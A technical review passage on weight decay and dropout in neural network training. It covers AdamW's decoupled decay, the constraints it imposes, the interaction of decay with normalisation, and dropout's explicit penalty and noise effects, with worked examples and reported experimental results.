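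A different penalty can match the shrinking step if the optimiser divides the gradient of weight $i$ by a number $s_i$ that never changes. Try a penalty $\sum_i c_i w_i^2$. Its gradient is $2c_iw_i$, and the optimiser turns this into a change of $-2\eta c_iw_i/s_i$. Setting that equal to $-\delta w_i$ gives $c_i=\delta s_i/(2\eta)$, so the optimiser in effect minimises

$$L(w)+\frac{\delta}{2\eta}\sum_i s_i w_i^2 .$$

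The formula in Loshchilov and Hutter's main text appears to divide by the learning rate twice, while the proof in their appendix has the coefficient derived here. Compared with a plain L2 penalty, decoupled decay penalises weights with large gradients more heavily. In the table's example, it penalises the first weight 100 times as heavily as the second. In practice, Adam changes $s_i$ at every step, so the result describes AdamW only approximately.

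The algebra does not show that equal shrinkage is better. Loshchilov and Hutter offer a theoretical argument, due to Laurence Aitchison, that treats training as tracking the best value of each weight while the other weights change. The argument assumes that this best value drifts towards zero, so the pull towards zero does not depend on how uncertain the optimiser is about the weight. Because the drift is an assumption, the case for AdamW rests mostly on experiments.

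### What the AdamW experiments found

Loshchilov and Hutter trained a residual network with 11.6 million weights on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, over a grid of learning rates and decay strengths. They tried a fixed learning rate, one that dropped in steps and one that fell along a cosine curve. AdamW beat Adam with an L2 penalty under all three schedules, and the gap was wider under the better schedules. Adam's best results with the penalty were about as good as its best without it. AdamW's best results rivalled those of SGD, which matters for the dispute over whether Adam generalises worse than SGD.

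They then trained a network with 25.6 million weights for 1,800 epochs, trying 12 penalty strengths for Adam and 7 decay strengths for AdamW. At the default learning rate of 0.001, AdamW's test error was 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms (a drop from 4.0% to 3.4%, for instance, would be 15%). They report the same relative improvement on ImageNet32x32, a set of 1.2 million photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

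Part of the gain came from better fitting, since AdamW often reached a lower training loss. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore also plotted test error against training loss for the best setting of each method. At similar training losses, AdamW had the lower test error on both data sets, which suggests that it also generalised better. Erhan and colleagues had used the same comparison at matched training loss for pre-training. The evidence for AdamW covers only image classification with many passes over the data, and Loshchilov and Hutter asked for tests on a wider range of tasks.

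The best decay strength also decreased as the number of training steps increased. Loshchilov and Hutter proposed making it inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. An epoch of ImageNet32x32 has 24 times as many steps as one of CIFAR-10, so under this rule the strength tuned on CIFAR-10 would have been about five times too large for ImageNet32x32. They based the rule on few experiments and expected better rules to exist.

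Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, reproduced AdamW's advantage on CIFAR-10 with another residual network, where it was around 0.5% on the validation set. They explain it quite differently, by how fast the layers change.

### Constraint: the box around AdamW's weights

AdamW does not minimise the training loss plus an L2 penalty, but it does keep its weights within limits. Write its step for one weight as $w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)w_t-\eta u_t$, and suppose for now that $u_t$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$. Then

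$$|w_{t+1}|\le(1-\eta\lambda)|w_t|+\eta ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |w_{t+1}|-\frac1\lambda\le(1-\eta\lambda)\left(|w_t|-\frac1\lambda\right).$$

At a weight of exactly $1/\lambda$, weight decay shrinks the weight by $\eta$, which is as much as the gradient part can add in one step. A weight above $1/\lambda$ therefore loses at least a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its excess at every step, and a weight below $1/\lambda$ stays below it. SGD has no such limit, because its steps grow with the gradient.

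Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, used this to find where AdamW ends up. They assumed gradients computed on the whole training set, learning rates that never increase but have an infinite sum, and an averaging period for the squared gradient at least as long as that for the gradient. If AdamW converges under these assumptions, the end point satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for minimising the training loss with every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. Each weight then either has zero gradient or is at a limit, where moving it slightly further out would reduce the loss.

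A box of this kind acts differently from a penalty. Suppose that the training loss is $\frac12(w-4)^2$, with its minimum at 4.

| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Limit $1/\lambda$ | End point with L2 penalty | End point with the box constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.64 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.67 | 2.00 |

A penalty always moves the solution a little. The box changes nothing until the limit is tight, and then it stops the weight completely.

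When many solutions fit the data, decay affects which one the optimiser reaches, even inside the box. In the two-weight model with one training example, every pair with $w_1+2w_2=5$ has zero loss. AdamW's gradient steps move both weights by equal amounts, so they leave $w_1-w_2$ unchanged, while decay shrinks this difference at every step. From any starting point, AdamW with a shrinking learning rate and a decay coefficient below 0.6 therefore ends near $(1.67, 1.67)$. SGD's gradient steps go along $(1, 2)$ and leave $2w_1-w_2$ unchanged, so decay shrinks that quantity instead and SGD ends near $(1, 2)$. Adam with a small L2 penalty also ends near $(1, 2)$, as before. So AdamW and Adam with L2 can learn different predictions from the same data, with almost the same training loss. Xie and Li count AdamW's bias towards particular solutions as implicit regularisation.

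Adam's steps can exceed the assumed size of 1. With the default averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, a sudden large gradient after a run of near-zero gradients produces a step of $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}\approx 3.2$. Xie and Li proved that the average step still stays within about 1 if the constants are equal, or if $\eta\lambda$ is much smaller than one minus the second constant. They tested this on a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text, with weight decay coefficients of 1 and 2. The largest weight stayed within the respective limits of 1 and 0.5 when the condition held, but exceeded them with the default constants.

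With more common settings, such as $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the condition holds easily, but the limit is then 10 and probably seldom matters. Xie and Li think weights are unlikely to reach the limit when gradients are noisy. If the gradients are pure noise, a formula from Kosson and colleagues gives a typical weight of $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, or about 0.04 with these settings.

The constraint can also help optimisation. Xie and Li built a loss function of 100 variables whose minimum lies inside the box, and started from points that were mostly outside it. There were no data to overfit, but decay still made the loss fall faster because it brought the variables into the right region sooner.

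### The same constraint for Muon

Muon's update $UV^\top$ has all its singular values at 1. It can therefore stretch no input vector to more than its own length. The largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector is its spectral norm, written $\lVert W\rVert_{\text{op}}$. The argument for AdamW's single weights carries over to whole matrices:

$$\lVert W_{t+1}\rVert_{\text{op}}\le(1-\eta\lambda)\lVert W_t\rVert_{\text{op}}+\eta .$$

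Muon with decoupled decay thus limits the spectral norm of each matrix to at most $1/\lambda$. In *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved that a matrix starting outside this limit approaches it exponentially fast. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the learning rates and the noise, training converges to points that satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising the loss within the limit.

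A spectral limit is closer to the early idea of smoothness than a limit on individual weights is. If a layer's spectral norm is at most 10, the layer can amplify a change in its input at most tenfold. In practice the limit is often looser, because a common version of Muon multiplies the update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension to make its steps about as large as AdamW's. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and $\lambda=0.1$, this raises the limit from 10 to 64.

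### When the size of the weights has no effect

In many layers of most modern networks, scaling down the weights does not change the function the network computes, although all these accounts assume that it does. Batch normalisation, introduced in 2015, subtracts the mean from each unit's input and divides by the standard deviation, both computed over the current batch. If all the weights leading into a unit double, the mean and standard deviation double too, so the output stays the same.

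van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew the consequence that an L2 penalty on such weights has no regularising effect. The network can make the penalty as small as it likes by shrinking the weights, and still compute exactly the same function. What does change is the speed of learning.

To see how, write the invariance as $L(\alpha w)=L(w)$ for every $\alpha>0$. Differentiating with respect to $w$ gives $\nabla L(\alpha w)=\nabla L(w)/\alpha$, so weights twice as large have gradients half as large. An SGD step is therefore half as long, relative to weights that are twice as large. The effective learning rate, which governs how fast the function changes, is

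$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ shows that the gradient is at right angles to $w$. By Pythagoras, each gradient step makes the weight vector longer, while decay makes it shorter. Let $G$ be the typical size of the gradient when $\lVert w\rVert=1$, so that at other lengths it is $G/\lVert w\rVert$. One step gives

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2+\frac{\eta^2G^2}{\lVert w_t\rVert^2}.$$

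The length stops changing when the two effects cancel. Leaving out the tiny term in $(\eta\lambda)^2$, this happens when $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2=\eta^2G^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$, and so

$$\lVert w\rVert=\left(\frac{\eta G^2}{2\lambda}\right)^{1/4},\qquad \eta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{G}.$$

The effective learning rate grows as the square root of the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. Van Laarhoven's paper gives the learning rate divided by the decay under this root, but its formula for the length of the weights leads to the product, as does the analysis by Kosson and colleagues.

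With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, the weight vector turns by about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}=0.01$ radians per step, or 0.6 degrees. Quadrupling the decay doubles that angle. More decay therefore makes such a layer learn faster, the opposite of what one would expect if decay worked by limiting complexity. Without decay, the weights keep growing and the angle per step falls to about $1/\sqrt{2t}$ after $t$ steps if the starting length is small.

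Van Laarhoven tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. With SGD, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the penalty, as expected if only their product matters. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, the penalty had almost no influence unless it was very large.

### Getting the benefit without decay

If decay matters mainly through the step size, setting the step size directly should make decay unnecessary. Kosson and colleagues left decay out, held the length of each unit's weight vector fixed, and rotated the vector by the angle that decay would have produced at equilibrium.

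| Task (measure) | AdamW | Same settings, no decay | Fixed length, same settings | Fixed length, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual network (accuracy, %) | 92.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 | – |
| ImageNet, small vision transformer (accuracy, %) | 72.1 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| German–English translation (BLEU score, higher is better) | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 | 34.7 |
| Web text, 124M-weight language model (loss) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 | – |

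The fixed-length runs matched AdamW on every task, though two of them needed some retuning. In the translation task, decay was too weak to have any effect within the run, so imposing its equilibrium angle from the start hurt performance. The runs without decay kept AdamW's other settings, and tuning their learning rate might have narrowed the gap. Still, the fixed-length runs show that decay's benefit on these tasks does not require shrinking weights.

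The same analysis may explain why AdamW outperforms Adam with L2. In AdamW the equilibrium angle depends only on the settings, so all normalised layers turn at about the same speed. With an L2 penalty it also depends on the size of each layer's gradients. In the best run with Adam and L2 on CIFAR-10, the speeds of different layers varied by a factor of about 30. When Kosson and colleagues forced the layers to turn equally fast, Adam with L2 roughly matched AdamW. This suggests that much of what Loshchilov and Hutter attributed to better regularisation came from better balanced steps. That is consistent with their finding at matched training loss, since step sizes can also influence which solution training reaches.

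The theory of normalised layers does not cover a whole network. A classifier's last layer usually has no normalisation after it, so the size of its weights determines how confident the predictions are, and decay can limit that confidence. Transformers are not strictly scale-invariant either, although Kosson and colleagues found that the weights in transformer layers often turned at close to the predicted speed. Accuracy still varied when the team changed $\eta$ and $\lambda$ but kept $\eta\lambda$ constant, because biases and similar parameters normally have no decay and change at a speed set by $\eta$ alone.

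With AdamW, the squared length of the weights approaches its equilibrium value over roughly $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is about 17,000 steps for $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$. In a shorter run, their starting length influences the effective learning rate throughout.

### Decay that follows the schedule

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. If $\lambda$ stays constant, the equilibrium length also falls, because it depends on $\eta/\lambda$. The effective learning rate therefore falls only in proportion to the square root of $\eta$. Cutting $\eta$ to a tenth cuts the effective rate to about a third, once the weights have adjusted.

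Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, proposes lowering the decay coefficient in proportion to the learning rate. The shrinkage per step changes from $\eta_t\lambda$ to

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{\eta_{\max}}\,\lambda ,$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest learning rate of the run. In a normalised layer trained with SGD or AdamW, this would keep the equilibrium length constant and make the effective learning rate follow the schedule exactly. As Apte acknowledges, Aaron Defazio had published the same rule in 2025, to stop gradients from growing late in training. Apte extended it to Muon and gave it a different justification.

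That justification treats the training minimum as the target. Constant decay can prevent the optimiser from reaching it. For the loss $\frac12(w-4)^2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, SGD ends at 3.64 instead of 4, and Muon can never reach a matrix outside its spectral limit. If the learning rates have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, the scaled rule applies only a finite amount of decay in total, and its effect vanishes in the long run. Apte proved that SGD and Muon then keep the convergence guarantees they have without decay, provided the weights stay bounded. Krogh and Hertz used decay to avoid the training minimum, because it contained noise. Apte regards missing the minimum as a flaw, arguing that modern training sets are so large that overfitting is unlikely.

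The experiments used language models with 73 to 932 million weights, trained with Muon on 18 to 197 billion tokens. Scaled decay lowered the validation loss at all four sizes, including from 2.675 to 2.630 for the largest model. It also matched standard decay's best loss in 22–29% fewer steps. According to Apte, Thinking Machines Lab trained its large model Inkling with a shrinking step proportional to $\eta_t^2$ and reported that the overall size of the weights stayed stable.

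The source of the gain is less clear. Both methods used $\lambda=0.1$ and the same cosine schedule, in which the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. Over this schedule, scaled decay applies about 27% less decay in total, so standard decay with a smaller constant coefficient might have recovered part of the difference. At the end of the largest runs, the typical weight was 0.16 with scaled decay and 0.029 with standard decay. The last steps were therefore more than five times smaller relative to the weights with scaled decay, and standard decay might have closed more of the gap if the learning rate had fallen lower.

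## Dropout and its two regularising effects

Weight decay acts on the weights, whereas dropout disturbs the signals that pass between units during training. Averaged over all possible disturbances, this amounts to adding a penalty to the training loss. Dropout also makes the gradient at each step noisier, and this noise has a separate regularising effect.

### The algorithm

The dropout rate $q$ is the probability with which a unit's output becomes zero. For each training example, the procedure is:

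1. For every unit in a layer, draw a number that is 0 with probability $q$ and 1 with probability $1-q$. These numbers form the mask.
2. Multiply each unit's output by its number in the mask and divide by $1-q$.
3. Pass the results to the next layer, which gets its own mask.
4. Compute the loss and its gradient in the thinned network that remains. Weights attached to a missing unit get a gradient of zero from this example.
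5. Average the gradients over the batch and let the optimiser take its usual step.

During training with $q=0.5$, for instance, applying the mask $(1, 0, 1)$ to the outputs $(2, 1, 3)$ and dividing by 0.5 gives $(4, 0, 6)$. At test time all units are active and there is no division. Dividing during training keeps each unit's average output the same as at test time. Hinton and colleagues originally left out the division and halved the outgoing weights at test time instead. The two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and starting weights are also rescaled.

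Typical early dropout rates were 0.5 for hidden units and 0.2 for inputs. Each example trains a different thinned network, so the gradients are noisy and partly cancel. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend 10 to 100 times the usual learning rate, or momentum of 0.95 to 0.99. Training still took two to three times as long as without dropout.

### The original reasons

The first reason for dropout was to prevent co-adaptation, in which units rely on particular partners. Srivastava and colleagues use conspiracies as an analogy, arguing that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

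"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" compares two networks trained to reconstruct handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. Single units in the dropout network detected strokes, edges and spots, while those in the other network did not seem to detect anything meaningful. However, both networks reconstructed new digits about equally well, so this comparison does not link the cleaner features to better generalisation.

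Some support comes from theory. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) solves a simplified model in which one network learns from the noisy outputs of another. Early in training, dropout helps over a wider range of settings when the learning network has more hidden units, as one would expect if dropout prevents harmful co-adaptation. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) finds that, in a similar model, dropout makes the network approach the true function more slowly because each unit gets fewer updates, though the network's error on new examples ends up lower.

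The second reason was model averaging. Averaging the predictions of many different networks nearly always helps, but training them separately takes a lot of computation. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ thinned networks that share the same weights, and dropout trains a random sample of them. The full network is then used in place of their average. With one hidden layer and a softmax output (which turns a score for each class into probabilities), the full network's probabilities are exactly the geometric mean of those of all the thinned networks, rescaled to add up to 1. This is because the scores are linear in the mask, so their average over all masks is the score in the full network.

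In deeper networks this is only an approximation, but a good one. On handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 random thinned networks to match the single full network, and averaging more improved the results only slightly.

The averaging idea also has a Bayesian version. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, which reflects how well each setting explains the data. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (Li, Schmidt-Hieber and Wu, 2024) cites a 2016 result by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani that dropout training can be interpreted as fitting an approximation to this posterior. Random masks then act as draws from the approximation, and the spread of predictions across masks serves as a measure of uncertainty. *A Bayesian encourages dropout* (2014) had already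 interpreted the masks as draws from a posterior over thinned networks.

The main objection to treating dropout as Bayesian averaging is that the data do not determine the probabilities of the masks. At a dropout rate of 0.5, every thinned network counts equally, however badly it fits, whereas a true posterior gives more weight to networks that fit well and narrows as data accumulate. On a genetics task with 2,932 training examples, a Bayesian network scored 623 on a measure where higher is better, a dropout network scored 567, and an ordinary network with early stopping scored 440. Dropout achieved much of the Bayesian network's gain over early stopping with far less computation.

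### Early results

Hinton and colleagues reported large improvements on several standard tests in 2012:

| Test | Comparison without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 160 errors in 10,000 | about 130, or 110 with dropout on the pixels too |
| TIMIT, speech recognition | 22.7% errors | 19.7% errors |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 48.6% errors | 42.4% errors |

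The digit result overstates the effect of dropout. The figure of 160 was the best published one for an ordinary network, while the dropout networks also had a cap on the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. When Srivastava and colleagues later compared these methods in a single architecture, the error was 1.62% with an L2 penalty, 1.35% with the cap alone and 1.05% with the cap and dropout, so nearly half of the gain over the L2 penalty came from the cap. The ImageNet comparison isolates the effect of dropout better, because both networks had the cap.

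### Linear regression: a penalty scaled by the data

For a linear model one can work out exactly what dropout does to the objective. The model predicts $\sum_j w_jx_j$ and the loss is the squared error. Dropout on the inputs replaces $x_j$ by $x_j(1+\eta_j)$, where $\eta_j$ is $-1$ with probability $q$ and $q/(1-q)$ otherwise. This $\eta_j$ has mean zero and variance $q/(1-q)$. The error becomes

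$$\Big(y-\sum_j w_jx_j\Big)-\sum_j w_jx_j\eta_j .$$

Squaring it and averaging over the masks removes all the cross terms, because the $\eta_j$ are independent and have mean zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[\text{loss}]=\Big(y-\sum_j w_jx_j\Big)^2+\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j (w_jx_j)^2 .$$

Take weights $(1, 1)$, inputs $(2, 0.5)$ and a rate of 0.5. The factor $q/(1-q)$ is then 1, and the extra term is $4+0.25=4.25$. Listing all four masks confirms it. Suppose the target is 2.5, which the full model predicts perfectly:

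| Inputs kept | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 6.25 |
| Only the first | 4 | 2.25 |
| Only the second | 1 | 2.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 6.25 |

The average squared error is 4.25.

So dropout is an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each weight, set by the size of that weight's input. In the example, it penalises the first weight 16 times as heavily as the second, although both weights are 1. A plain L2 penalty depends on the input's units. If an input is measured in centimetres instead of metres, its weight becomes 100 times smaller and the penalty on that weight 10,000 times smaller. The dropout penalty stays the same because it depends only on the product of weight and input.

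This changes which solution training favours. In the earlier model with the single example $x=(1,2)$ and target 5, a very small L2 penalty led to weights of about $(1,2)$. A very small dropout rate instead moves the minimum to about $(2.5, 1.25)$, where each input contributes 2.5 to the prediction. The solution $(-3,4)$ fits equally well, but its contributions of $-3$ and 8 are useful only together, and its dropout penalty is almost six times as large. In this simple case, penalising squared contributions is the same as discouraging co-adaptation.

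A weakness of the penalty is that it shrinks well-determined and noisy weights by the same share when the inputs are uncorrelated. Each input's variance then cancels out of the minimisation, and every weight ends at $(1-q)$ times its best fit. Suppose the two directions in the earlier example, with curvatures 1 and 0.01, are two separate inputs. The best dropout rate, about 0.45, gives an expected squared error of 0.56, whereas an L2 penalty of 0.04 gave 0.21. Dropout does better when inputs that vary little have large true weights, because an L2 penalty would suppress those weights.

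Li and colleagues give a formula for the solution when the inputs are correlated. It is the ordinary least-squares solution with every product of two different inputs multiplied by $1-q$, apart from the overall factor $1-q$. Dropout thus fits the weights as though the inputs were less correlated than they are.

### Logistic models: confident predictions and rare features

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the analysis to a broader family that includes logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer. If $z$ is the weighted sum of the inputs, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^z)-yz$. Dropout does not change the average of $yz$, because the noise has mean zero. Only the first part changes, so the penalty does not depend on the labels. Expanding it to second order gives, for training examples $i$ with predicted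 probabilities $p_i$,

$$R(w)\approx\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2w_j^2 .$$

The new factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.01 for one of 99%. A large weight therefore adds little to the penalty if the model's predictions are confident whenever the weight's input is nonzero, and it adds nothing on examples where the input is zero. The penalty thus favours rare but informative features, such as an unusual word that indicates a document's topic.

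Wager and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. With 75 training examples, the model trained with dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases that had an active informative feature, compared with 66% for the model trained with an L2 penalty. Over all test cases, the figures were 55% and 53%. They had designed the data to suit dropout, so the result confirms the mechanism but does not show how common such data are.

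They add that dropout favours only those rare, informative features that work together with other features to produce a confident prediction. In a logistic model, dropout can therefore even reward a kind of co-adaptation, which fits poorly with the original reasoning for it.

The exact penalty can behave unlike an L2 penalty. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that for linear classifiers the penalty need not be convex, can fall as a weight grows, and can stay bounded however large the weights become. For example, with a single input of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5, the penalty never exceeds 0.35. The paper also constructs data sources for which dropout works better than an L2 penalty, and others for which the L2 penalty works better.

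### Separating the penalty from the noise

All these derivations average over the masks, but training uses one random mask per example at each step, so the gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient of the averaged loss. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, asked whether this noise has an effect of its own. They call the penalty the explicit effect and the influence of the noise the implicit effect.

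To separate the two effects, they computed the gradient for $k$ different masks on each example and averaged the results. Averaging leaves the expected objective unchanged but divides the variance of the mask noise by $k$. If dropout worked only through its penalty, $k$ should make little difference to the test loss.

It made a large difference in LSTMs, an older kind of language model, trained on two small text collections, Penn Treebank (0.9 million tokens) and WikiText-2 (2.1 million tokens). Validation perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, got steadily worse as $k$ increased, so the noise helps. Even with 32 masks, where little noise remains, the network overfitted less than one without dropout, so the penalty also helps by itself.

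Wei and colleagues then restored the noise by adding a scaled difference between the gradients for two further random masks. The difference averages to zero, so it does not change the objective, and the scaling factor $\sqrt{\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1k)}$ gives it the same variance as the noise that averaging had removed. Training with four masks then performed as well as ordinary dropout, which rules out the possibility that averaging did harm in some other way.

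### Replacing dropout with formulas

The next step was to reproduce both effects without any masks. For a hidden layer with outputs $h_j$, a second-order expansion of the loss $\ell$ gives the penalty

$$R\approx\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j h_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial h_j^2}.$$

(The paper prints the factor as $q/(q-1)$, which has the wrong sign.) For a linear model with squared loss, this is the penalty derived above. Wei and colleagues simplified it further by omitting the part that comes from the network's curvature. The result penalises a network if small changes in its hidden layers would change its predictions, especially for words to which it assigns intermediate probabilities. They also derived a formula for gradient noise that can replace the implicit effect.

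| Method (validation perplexity, lower is better) | LSTM, Penn Treebank | Transformer-XL, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 | 29.45 |
| Tuned L2 penalty | 112.04 | – |
| Penalty formula only | 84.52 | 24.12 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 | 23.39 |
| Penalty and noise formulas | 72.99 | – |

On Penn Treebank, the two formulas together fully replaced dropout, using strengths taken from the theory without tuning. The penalty alone achieved about 70% of dropout's improvement in loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The L2 penalty achieved little, so in this case dropout was clearly more than another form of weight decay. The weighting towards uncertain words was essential. A version that treated all words equally reduced perplexity only to 108.76, even after thorough tuning. The formulas made training about three times slower, so their value lies in explaining dropout.

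The noise mattered less with more data. A larger model trained on WikiText-103, which has 103 million tokens, reached a perplexity of 23.39 with one dropout mask per example and 23.14 with four, so dropout's benefit in these runs came almost entirely from its penalty. On a fifth of that text, averaging four masks raised perplexity from 46.05 to 47.40.

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, reached a similar split by a different route, though they call both parts implicit. For a network with squared loss and dropout only in the last hidden layer, they derived one term that does not depend on the learning rate $\eta$ and another equal to

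$$\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{drop}}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $L_{\text{drop}}$ is the training loss under a random mask. The first term is the penalty from the linear model, applied to the last hidden layer. They trained a network on 1,000 handwritten digits at a small learning rate, where the second term hardly matters. With the penalty in place of dropout, test accuracy was about the same as with dropout, over 88%, compared with 79% without either.

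Zhang and Xu consider the penalty the more important of the two effects for generalisation, but the experiments on small text collections suggest that this does not always hold. Their second term explains why the noise effect depends on the optimiser as well as on dropout. It grows with the learning rate, so the same dropout rate can regularise more strongly at one learning rate than at another.

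In *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) proved that even in linear regression, for many data sets, dropout noise keeps the weights fluctuating around the penalised solution indefinitely if the learning rate is fixed. Li and colleagues analyse a version in which gradient descent uses the whole data set and one dropout mask per step. In that version, the lasting noise comes only from correlations between inputs.

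### When dropout lowers the training loss

A regulariser normally raises the training loss. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, found an exception by using dropout only at the start of training and then switching it off. They call this early dropout. A small vision transformer, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, gave these results:

| Method | Final training loss | Validation accuracy |
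|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 3.443 | 73.9% |
| Dropout throughout, rate 0.1 | 3.885 | 67.9% |
| Early dropout | 3.394 | 74.3% |

The gain in accuracy is small, but each figure is an average of three runs, and the typical standard deviation between runs was only 0.14 points. Two other small architectures gained 0.3 and 0.4 points, also with lower training loss. Since the network fitted the training data better, early dropout helped optimisation here.

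Liu and colleagues explain this by the direction of the gradients. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, the gradients of different batches agreed more with dropout than without it, and were closer to the gradient of the whole training set. The steps were smaller, but the weights moved further from their starting point because successive steps cancelled less. After about 1,000 steps, dropout made the gradients less accurate. Two further results fit the explanation. Early dropout hardly helped with batches of 8,192 images, whose gradients are already accurate, and it did nothing for a larger transformer that was prone to overfitting.

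Later tests on language models give little support to using dropout only early in training. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 50 million weights on web text. Lowering the dropout rate gradually from 0.1 to zero over the first 5,000 steps improved perplexity from 2.29 to 2.26, a gain they describe as minor. Switching dropout off abruptly at step 5,000 worsened perplexity to 2.33. In the earlier tests on photographs, an abrupt switch had worked about as well as a gradual one.

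Hillier and colleagues also report that dropout made gradient directions vary more throughout training, which contradicts the proposed explanation. But their notation does not make clear whether they measured how much the gradients differ or how much they agree. If they measured agreement, the result would support the explanation.

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) used dropout for the first 35% of training in models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, and both models did worse than they did without dropout. They were trained on small batches of 32 and 4 passages of text, so more consistent gradients should have been especially valuable. Here, too, dropout was switched off abruptly, which leaves open whether a gradual schedule would have done better.

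The early benefit may also depend on the learning rate. In the simplified model of *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, dropout is unnecessary early in training if the learning rate is well chosen. On photographs, early dropout helped whether or not training began with a period of lower learning rates, so an initial learning rate that is too high is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

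## Image classifiers and small tasks: what the remedies change when data are reused

A network trained on the same examples dozens of times can memorise them, so weight decay and dropout should matter most when data are reused. Both often improve results on new data then, though researchers disagree about whether weight decay does so by acting as a penalty on large weights.

### AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet, a network of 60 million weights, to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. The network went through the data about 90 times. It used dropout at a rate of 0.5 in two of its fully connected layers, because without dropout it overfitted substantially. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

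AlexNet also used an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.0005. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that this small amount of decay lowered even the training error. Regularisers normally raise training error, so here decay must have helped the optimiser. They gave no figures for a run without decay, so the size of the effect is unknown. A higher effective learning rate is one possible cause, although that explanation usually depends on batch normalisation, which AlexNet predates.

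### Random labels

A network can memorise random labels even with dropout and weight decay on, which suggests that these regularisers don't work mainly by limiting what it can memorise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training picture a random label. With regularisers off, all their CIFAR-10 networks fitted more than 99% of these labels, while test accuracy stayed at the chance level of 10%. On ImageNet, the Inception V3 network memorised 95.2% of 1.28 million random labels without dropout and weight decay, and 91.2% with them.

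The one exception was a small version of AlexNet. With weight decay, it fitted the true labels perfectly but failed to converge on random labels. Decay seems to have worked as a regulariser should in that network, preventing memorisation while still allowing learning.

The team then trained on the true labels and switched the regularisers on and off. On CIFAR-10, random crops of the images helped more than weight decay did:

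| Network (test accuracy on CIFAR-10, %) | Crops and decay | Crops only | Decay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 |

Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every one of these runs. On ImageNet the regularisers made a much larger difference:

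| Regularisers (Inception V3 on ImageNet) | Training accuracy | Final test accuracy | Best test accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, dropout and decay | 92.2% | 77.8% | – |
| Augmentation only | 92.3% | 73.0% | – |
| Decay only | 90.6% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| None | 99.5% | 59.8% | 63.2% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation "is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". Whether it is necessary depends on what counts as good generalisation. The unregularised network's test accuracy of 59.8% was far above the chance level of 0.1%, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 40 points without regularisers and 14 with all of them. The unregularised network ranked the right class among its top five predictions 80.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the much older AlexNet, which used both weight decay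 and dropout.

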